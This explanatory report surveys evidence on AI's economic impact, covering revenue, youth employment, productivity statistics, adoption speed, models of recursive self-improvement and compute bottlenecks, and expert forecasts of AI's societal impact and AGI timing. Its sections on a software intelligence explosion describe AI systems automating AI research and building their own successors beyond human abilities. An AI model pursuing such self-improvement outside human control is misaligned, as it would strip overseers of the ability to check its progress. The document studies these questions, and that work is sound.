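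AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly. In August 2026, the Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Together, that equals about 0.35% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and some of the money came from abroad. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers gain from what they buy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%. The tool may still have been worth the price, since $856 is far less than a programmer's monthly salary.

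The clearest sign of an effect outside software may be in jobs for young people. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19%.

Other studies that Karger and colleagues review make the cause less certain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but they were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. A general fall in demand for some kinds of work might explain part of the decline. Wages in the exposed sectors have not fallen, and the overall mix of occupations has been fairly stable. Even if AI caused the whole decline among young workers, it could be replacing beginners without making the economy much more productive.

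### The national figures

The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September. Within a month the bureau raised this to 4.3%, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. That is more than economists expect even if AI progress is rapid. But it covers a single quarter, and growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025.

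Much of the recent growth comes from building AI, not from using it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Imported chips don't add anything at first, because statisticians count them as investment and then subtract them as imports.

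Productivity is a better test, since it compares output with hours worked. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026) and by 2.1% over the year to that quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. This improvement began before ChatGPT existed, and growth in the latest year was no better than the average since 2019. The productivity figures came out before the revision to GDP, so they may rise.

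A large gain in one industry can easily be too small to detect in these numbers. If AI let every programmer produce 30% more finished software, national output would rise by about 0.6%, because software work is about 2% of the economy. Spread over four years, that is 0.15 points a year, much less than the 0.9 points by which the bureau revised its estimate for a single quarter.

The national figures may also miss some of AI's benefits, partly because many chatbots are free. In addition, when employees spend time learning to use AI or redesigning their work around it, statisticians count the hours but not the skills and methods that the firm gains. Measured productivity can therefore be too low while firms prepare and too high when the preparation pays off. Errors like these could make an 8 look like a 7 for some years, but they could hardly hide a change as large as the Industrial Revolution,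 which people would notice in their jobs and homes.

### Slow adoption or a small effect?

Suppose AI had raised national output by 1%. It might have raised output by 20% in the 5% of work where people used it well, or by 2% in half of all work. If the same gains spread to all work, AI would raise national output by 20% in the first case but only 2% in the second.

Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" in *My AI Opinions* (2026) as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten.

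Alexander estimates that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster because it could help with its own adoption. He thinks regulation is the main reason adoption might take longer than ten years. But he notes that regulation has delayed Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years, and he thinks success in less regulated jobs would help AI win approval in more regulated ones.

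By this definition, the gap has probably not begun, because today's AI still can't do most jobs without human help. The modest national figures of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that AI will spread slowly once it is good enough.

The diffusion gap also measures how many jobs AI does, not how much output rises. If AI did half of all cognitive work for free and the people it displaced found no other productive work, Jones and Tonetti's assumptions imply that total output would rise by about 8% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, or 20% with an elasticity of 0.5. Spread over ten years, this would add 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. Over three years, it would add 2.6 to 6.3 points, but growth would then slow again. So even very fast adoption would not make AI a 9 unless AI also did much of the remaining work or the displaced people found other productive work.

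To tell slow adoption from a small effect, researchers need to look at the people and firms that already use AI heavily.

| Evidence to look for | If adoption is slow | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per worker at firms that have used AI heavily for years | Well above those of similar firms | Close to those of similar firms |
| Use of the apps released in 2025 and 2026 | Grows as people discover them | Stays low |
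| National productivity | Speeds up as AI does a larger share of work | Grows at about the same rate even when most work involves AI |

The evidence so far is mixed. He and colleagues found that developers gained more the longer they used AI, as one would expect if adoption were the problem. The other study found 17.3 times as much code but only 1.3 times as many releases, which fits a small effect better, at least until AI can do more of the later stages of development. Neither study includes sales.

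Generative AI assisted with an estimated 3.35% of American work hours in 2024, and the economists in Karger's survey expect that share to reach about 10% by 2030. If AI made that 10% of hours 20% more productive, national output would be only about 2% higher. At that rate of adoption, researchers could find out whether AI's effect is large by comparing firms, years before they could tell from national statistics.

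## Does AI research speed itself up?

AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. If it helped them build the next model sooner, AI could become far more capable while most firms were still learning to use the old one. AI's impact might then rise from a 9 to a 10 within a few years.

AI can keep accelerating AI research only if its contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing runaway progress, partly because each improvement was harder to find than the last.

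### When progress speeds up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two systems also need two months, and progress continues at the same pace. Progress speeds up if the doubling takes fewer papers (three would take a month and a half) and slows down if it takes more (six would take three months).

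Researchers summarise this with a number, *r*. It is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. If *E* is the total effort so far, efficiency is proportional to *E*^*r*. Once AI does all the research, the effort it adds each day is proportional to its efficiency, so

d*E*/d*t* ∝ *E*^*r*,

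and each doubling of *E* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.87 times as long if *r* is 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long if *r* is 0.7. In the table, the first doubling takes 100 days.

| Doubling of total effort | Days if *r* is 1.2 | Days if *r* is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 87 | 123 |
| 3rd | 76 | 152 |
| 5th | 57 | 230 |
| 10th | 29 | 650 |
| All ten | 579 | 3,028 |

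If *r* is 1.2, ten doublings take about 19 months and make the software about 4,000 times as efficient. If *r* is 0.7, they take more than eight years and make it 128 times as efficient. The formula for 1.2 gives infinite efficiency about six months after the tenth doubling, but in reality *r* would fall towards zero as the software approached the best the chips could run. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be only slightly above human level.

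Progress could be very fast for a while even if *r* were below 1. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency took a month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in less than a year, and the slowdown would become obvious only later.

### Estimates of *r*

Epoch AI has estimated *r* for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson collect its central estimates. The table compares them with an estimate for the American economy from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which measures how total factor productivity responds to research.

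| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| American economy | About 0.25 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning games from limited data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Research seems to yield much higher returns in software than in the economy as a whole, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the returns to AI research are above or below 1. For computer vision, the 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for chess comes from Stockfish, an open-source program with unusually good records. Its standard error is 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible.

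Chess also shows that a simple method of estimating *r* can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, but when Erdil and colleagues fitted the full model to the data, they found 0.825. The ratio is reliable only if effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for long enough. For most of AI, the data aren't good enough to get a much better estimate than this ratio gives.

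Eth and Davidson think *r* for AI is currently about 1 to 4. They start from Epoch's figures and make two adjustments, both based mostly on judgement. They first raise the figures because better training methods combine with better ways of using a trained model, and because new abilities matter as well as lower costs. They then reduce their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing.

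Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain why the evidence is so weak. A common measure of research effort is the number of papers published in a field, but counting only papers on language misses the work behind residual connections, an important technique that language models borrowed from computer vision. Measuring staff and computing at AI companies has a similar problem, because the companies use ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's growth since late 2022 imply an *r* just below 1.

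They also point out that the standard model puts no limit on how much research people can do at once. With enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At the pace since 2024, three years of progress is about 45 points on Epoch's capabilities index, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A reader on LessWrong complained that half the inputs to one important estimate in the paper came from asking five lab employees to guess.

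### Can AI think its way around a shortage of chips?

A researcher with an idea for a better model usually has to train a model to test it. Automated researchers could produce far more ideas, but that wouldn't give them more chips to test those ideas on. Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, compared with 10% for the final training of models it released.

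Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiments. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and computing as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means thinking can replace computing fairly easily. If so, an *r* above 1 would be enough for a runaway.

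However, the largest models kept growing, and a company with ten times as much computing power can't run any more full-size experiments if its best model also takes ten times as much to train. When Whitfill and Wu took this into account, they estimated an elasticity of −0.1. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra thinking useless without extra experiments. A runaway would then require progress so easy that even a fixed team of humans could keep accelerating it, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

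The two estimates rest on only 27 observations. The second is especially doubtful because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed it was always a third of training computing. They admit that this amounts to assuming the number of full-size experiments never changed. The data therefore can't show how companies adapt when that number rises or falls.

The elasticity also determines how much a shortage of chips would limit progress. Suppose computing makes up two thirds of research spending. Unlimited cognitive labor would then raise effective research effort by only 50% with an elasticity of 0.5, and about fivefold with an elasticity of 0.8. With an elasticity of exactly 1, there would be no ceiling, but Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective value of *r* would fall by two thirds, which would put all their estimates below 1.

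Davidson accepts, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that limited computing power is one of the strongest objections to a runaway driven by software. He and Eth reply that AI researchers could find mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and work more on tools and prompts, which need less computing power. More efficient software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale. But if the best models grew as quickly as efficiency improved, researchers still couldn't run more experiments at full size.

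Their best evidence is that OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. Small experiments can therefore reveal a lot about large models, but they may miss the improvements that matter most. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms raised training efficiency by about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times a year for the largest. If some methods work well only at a large scale, researchers without more chips might never discover them, or might be unable to use them.

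Training a new model also takes months. Eth and Davidson think this is more likely to delay a runaway than to prevent it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computing into the model.

### What the companies measured in 2026

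AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Most of these figures come from the companies' own staff or models.

| Measure | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, about their own work |
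| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Choosing what to do next in AI research | Mythos Preview beat humans 64% of the time; Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding agents | Rose 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | The workers, in a METR survey |

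AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but it is unclear by how much. Demirer and colleagues' comparison of code with finished software showed that lines of code are a poor measure of progress. The fourfold gain may also be an overestimate, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that the company values its agents more than it did, but the share could have started out tiny.

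In September OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), argues that OpenAI's models had hardly improved on real research tasks.

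An independent test also found a gap between doing the engineering and doing good research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that the agents lack judgement, which is hard to train because it is hard to test.

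Weak links can limit research as they limit an economy. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training still needs slightly more than half as much computing as before, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause such "growth spurts", which end when the part that AI can't improve uses most of the remaining computing.

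The spurts could last longer if AI learned to do more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: each chip does more research, and fewer tasks need a human. If every 1% improvement in technology cut the share of human-only tasks by 0.5%, doubling the level of technology would cut that share by about 29%. The paper's model leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments, so it covers only one of the two main obstacles.

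### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a rough test for 2026, when humans still do much of the research. They multiply *r* by how much software progress improves AI models, and by how much those improvements add to research effort. If the result is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

They take *r* to be 1, so doubling software efficiency would have to double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capabilities index, so by their estimate each point would have to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. At that rate,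 4.5 points would raise research effort by about 48%, well short of doubling it.

The average effect is probably below 9%, but the effect of the latest models could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the same calculation would give about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

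The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate *r* as a ratio of growth rates, a method that overstated *r* for chess by a factor of about three. If it did the same here, the threshold would be about 45% per point. But a newer Epoch estimate that counts every kind of software improvement puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, compared with the threefold they assume. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the feedback might already be strong enough.

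But tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with Epoch's index. Combined with the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, it should have raised the best score by about 25 points a year. The score has actually risen about 15 points a year since 2024, close to the 17 that threefold growth would imply. The threshold is therefore probably not as low as 7%, but 9% and 15% could both be wrong by a factor of two, so comparing them supports only weak conclusions.

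Revenue could also strengthen the feedback, because better models earn money that pays for chips to train still better ones. In an extended version of the test, Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this economic loop to that of the research loop, which is about 0.56 at 9% per point. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled and the index has risen by about 15 points. If better models caused all the revenue growth and the companies increased their spending on computing in proportion, the economic loop would add nearly 0.5, bringing the total to about 1. That probably overstates the effect of better models, because some of the growth came from people finding more uses for existing ones. Data centres also take years to build, so this loop would be much slower than one driven by software alone.

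Even if AI research accelerated, the economy might not grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration could be largely confined to areas such as algorithms, mathematics and programming. AI would then be unlikely to reach 10 unless it discovered a way to learn messier work, such as by learning from much less experience.

### Forecasts of a runaway

*AI 2027* is the most detailed public forecast of such an acceleration. In its scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. By March 2027, AI programmers better than any human make that progress about four times as fast. AI companies' use of coding agents in 2026 broadly fits the first stage, but there is no good evidence that overall progress is 50% faster.

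A gain of that size could easily go unnoticed in Epoch's index. If software normally contributes about seven points a year, a 50% speed-up would add only three or four more. The best score has risen only slightly faster since GPT-5 than before. A fourfold speed-up would be much easier to see, since it would add about 21 points a year. If the index were still rising by 15 points a year at the end of 2027, the scenario's account of that year would be clearly wrong.

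The AI Futures Project has moved to later dates than those in *AI 2027*. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, mostly defers to the newer dates. He prefers the later estimates of his colleague Eli Lifland to those of Daniel Kokotajlo, partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow algorithmic progress. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and doubts that anyone else knows it either.

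He still gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He thinks it could take longer than that for AI to actually be doing even half of those jobs. If he is right, AI could surpass the best humans before the economy has adapted to AI that matches ordinary workers.

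Leaders of AI companies have become more confident. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That month, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who thought some tentative trends suggested that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

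In November, Meta's Alexandr Wang warned that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, Common Dreams reports. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the real danger was the people who control AI.

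Company leaders see results that outsiders don't, so their views deserve some weight, but they also benefit when investors believe that their products are about to become much more powerful. A system could also build its successor, as Clark forecasts, without causing a runaway. If *r* were 0.7, for example, each generation would eventually take longer to build than the last.

In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8%. Both forecasts predate most of the progress in 2026, so they may now be too low. But unlike Clark's forecast, they cover the pace of progress.

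### Measurements that could settle it

Companies could answer much of the question by publishing data they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast software efficiency has grown since 2024, how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate *r* for the companies whose research matters most.

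A company could measure the effect of better models on its research by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one. If the new model were two points higher on Epoch's index and its users got 30% more research done, the effect would be about 15% per point. The trial would have to measure useful discoveries, since teams could write more code without discovering more.

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets to see how much they discover with each. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If extra researchers would help only when they also had extra computing, a shortage of computing would soon limit AI researchers too.

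Such tests could detect a runaway before the pace of progress visibly changed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying while progress still looks ordinary, and that progress can be fast without any self-amplification. In the same model, improvements that companies share can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single company is, so reports on each company's own feedback could miss it.

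The best evidence may come from a shortage of chips. Alexander expects computing supply to become a bottleneck around 2028. If software efficiency kept growing at least as fast as before while computing grew much more slowly, the main objection to a runaway would look weak. If growth in software efficiency slowed too, even with millions of AI researchers working on it, AI would probably take much longer to reach a 10.

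## What probabilities forecasters give each level

In spring 2026, a large panel of experts considered level 8 on Silver's scale the most likely outcome for AI by 2040, but gave AI a 35% chance of reaching at least level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed the group from 20 April to 11 May. Murphy and colleagues had first asked the panel the same question nine months earlier, in summer 2025.

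### The question and the panel

The question asked panel members for "the probability for AI achieving the following levels of net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. They divided 100% among levels 5 to 10, each of which had past inventions as reference points. The institute will never score the answers because they are subjective.

In its first three surveys, the panel included 339 experts: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also included 60 superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn about $170 per survey and typically spend 44 minutes on each one.

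Only about 7% of the experts on the institute's lists took part. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for differences in opinion between people with the same background. An economist who thinks AI is overhyped may be less willing to answer monthly questions about it than one who finds it exciting.

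The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. Across all the questions about AI progress, 7.8% of the comparisons between professions were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table shows each group's average probabilities.

| Level by the end of 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 | Public, 2025 |
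|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 37% | 30% | 34.5% | 57% |
| 8 | 31% | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| 9 or 10 | 32% | 35% | 31.5% | 22% |
| 10 alone | – | 11% | 8.5% | – |

Some of the change in the experts' answers could come from people joining or leaving the panel, so comparing only people who answered both times is better. Among them, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average changed little, from 7.18 to 7.25.

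Superforecasters changed their minds most. In 2025, their most common choice for the most likely level was 7, chosen by 38%. By 2026 it was 8, chosen by 43%. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

Among repeat respondents, 15% moved up by more than a whole level and 11% moved down by more than a whole level. AI models improved throughout those nine months, so such large downward changes suggest that many people's answers are only rough guesses and that a rise of 0.2 in the average deserves little weight by itself.

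### What the numbers imply

The experts' chance of a 10, given that AI reaches at least a 9, was

11% / (24% + 11%) ≈ 31%.

Superforecasters put the chance of a 10 at 27% if AI reaches at least a 9. Silver's rarity rule gives 10%, while thezvi thinks a 9 would lead almost inevitably to a 10. The experts are closer to the rule than to thezvi, but they don't treat AI as a typical invention. They put the chance of a 10 at about 16% if AI reaches at least an 8, compared with 1% under the rule.

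These ratios describe the group's averages and may not match any one expert's view. If one expert in ten were certain that AI would reach level 10 and the other nine each gave it a 1% chance, the average would be about 11%. Most of the panel would then agree with the rarity rule about level 10, even though the average doesn't fit it.

If each step on the scale means ten times the impact, the average level of about 8 understates AI's expected impact. A 10 would have a hundred times the impact of an 8, so weighting by the experts' probabilities gives an expected impact about 14 times that of an 8, or 9.1 on the scale. Roughly four fifths of that comes from the 11% chance of a 10. The exact multiple means little because impact has no agreed unit, but level 10's large share explains why someone could accept the panel's probabilities and still spend most of their time thinking about that level.

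### Reasons for high and low answers

Murphy and colleagues also collected written explanations in 2025. People who gave high answers often argued that AI differs from earlier inventions because it will first add to human intelligence and then surpass it. Some expected progress to build on itself, and one wrote that "AI will modify AI" and that 2040 is a long time away. Another argued that the Industrial Revolution helped bring about capitalism, and that a technology able to replace most human labour might force societies to adopt a new economic system, which would make it a 9.

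Experts who gave low answers mainly cited bottlenecks. One compared the economy to shipping. If the world's ships carried far more cargo, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost much more than it does now. AI could similarly expose thousands of obstacles that nobody notices today. Others noted that computers took about 25 years to change industry and the internet took decades to change people's lives. One doubted that AI would lead to much that ordinary people want to buy, such as better and cheaper healthcare.

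These are largely the same disagreements about weak links, adoption and self-improvement that divide the economists and AI researchers. But panel members also disagreed about AI's current level. Those who gave high answers mostly thought AI had already passed level 6, and many put it at 7 or even 8. Those who gave low answers often put it at 5 or 6, and one called it a "super-Google search". Someone who puts AI at 7 today has to expect only one more step by 2040 to answer 8, compared with three for someone who puts it at 5.

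The forecasters also disagreed about what counts as AI. One of the highest forecasts relied on nearly free clean energy, genetic design and quantum computing as well as AI. Another forecaster who expected the same future but credited AI with only part of it could reasonably have chosen a lower level.

### Metaculus on the five worlds

The forecasting website Metaculus lets anyone predict which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will come about by 2050. As of October 2025, 245 people had answered the question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Together they gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia, which leaves 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse combined.

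Futurama and AI-Dystopia both fall at levels 8 to 9, so Metaculus users gave those levels about 56%, close to the panel experts' 59%. Singularia falls at level 10, so Metaculus users gave that level at least 18%, compared with the experts' 11%. Part of the difference could come from the later date of the Metaculus forecast, which gives AI ten more years to reach level 10.

The website scores its users, which should encourage careful forecasts, but the incentive is weak here. Few people will adjust a forecast today for points they might get in 2050, and nobody would receive points if Paperclipalypse happened.

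### When AGI might arrive

In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would meet the survey's main definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

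The 2050 date is misleadingly early because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including that chance gives the following rough probabilities.

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance of AGI passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The chance for 2039 is surprisingly low compared with the experts' 35% chance that AI will be at least a 9 a year later. Even if AGI always led to a 9 at once, about 15 percentage points of that 35% would have to come from futures in which AI matters as much as farming did but doesn't meet the institute's definition of AGI. Billions of competent AI clerks and technicians might have that effect. Some experts may also have answered the two questions without comparing them.

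Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Murphy and colleagues quote several of their statements from 2025. Sam Altman thought developers would probably build it during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected a system with all human cognitive abilities in five to ten years, and said AI's impact would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The panel's version of the scale puts the Industrial Revolution at 9, so his prediction, taken literally, corresponds to a 10.

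Forecasters' past predictions give some reason for caution. In December 2024, Elon Musk said AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In late 2026, AI still couldn't do most jobs without human help.

The later AGI dates also affect how to interpret the forecasts for 2040. If AGI arrived in 2050 and then changed society as much as agriculture did, the correct answer could still be level 7 or 8. The experts' 30% for level 7 or below therefore includes futures in which AI has an enormous impact after 2040, as well as those in which it never does.

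### Forecasting events or forecasting votes

The institute misreported one of the panel's best-known results. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and its paper said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description in 2030, so the 23% was a predicted share of the panel, not the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained why this difference matters in a December 2025 post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

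Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The share of votes she should predict is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

She would answer 36% even though she believes the chance is 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did, so nobody knows which question the published figure is an answer to. The institute corrected its wording and said the error did not affect the report's main findings. It defended the question because it can score predictions about votes.

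This criticism applies partly to the AGI question, because the date depends on when most of the panel agrees that AGI has arrived. An expert who expected AGI in 2040 but thought her colleagues would take five years to accept it should answer 2045. The criticism doesn't apply to the scale question, where people give their own probabilities.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also argues in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the "slow" description assumes a great deal of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and that this could raise people's expectations. A co-author of the report replied that the scale question covers the full range of outcomes better. That seems right, since its lowest level is an impact no greater than that of a leading brand of windscreen wipers.

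But listing a level could also lead people to give it more probability than they otherwise would. Someone with no opinion who divided 100% evenly among the six levels would give levels 9 and 10 a combined 33%, almost the same as the experts' 35%. The experts did not divide it evenly, because they gave much more to level 8 than to level 10. Still, someone who thinks a 10 is nearly impossible might write 5% because the form has a box for it.

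The institute found a much larger effect of this kind in a 2023 survey. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. The panel's figures for level 10 might therefore be quite different with another answer format, while those for level 8 would probably change less.

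### How good is the forecasters' record?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Hadshar describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions. According to Murphy and colleagues, AI progress by 2025 had significantly exceeded both groups' forecasts.

The newer panel seems to have made the same mistake.

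| Question | What the panel expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Median expert: 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 | Mathematicians announced AI results on two of the problems in autumn 2026 |
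| METR's 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview was at 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest failure. A model that solves nearly all the hardest problems presumably does at least as well on the easier ones, so AI probably passed the experts' median forecast more than four years early. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

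The mathematics prize is harder to judge because the Clay Mathematics Institute has to report a solution, and at least three of five mathematicians must agree that AI's part was original, important and probably necessary. The institute normally waits at least two years before it considers an award, so the official answer for 2027 could still be no. Even a clear yes would not prove that the forecast was bad, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

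The record on METR's time-horizon measure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. It doubled to three hours before the survey closed, almost reaching what experts expected for December. The median expert predicted that AI would reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters predicted 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, it would have gone from three hours to eight in about six months.

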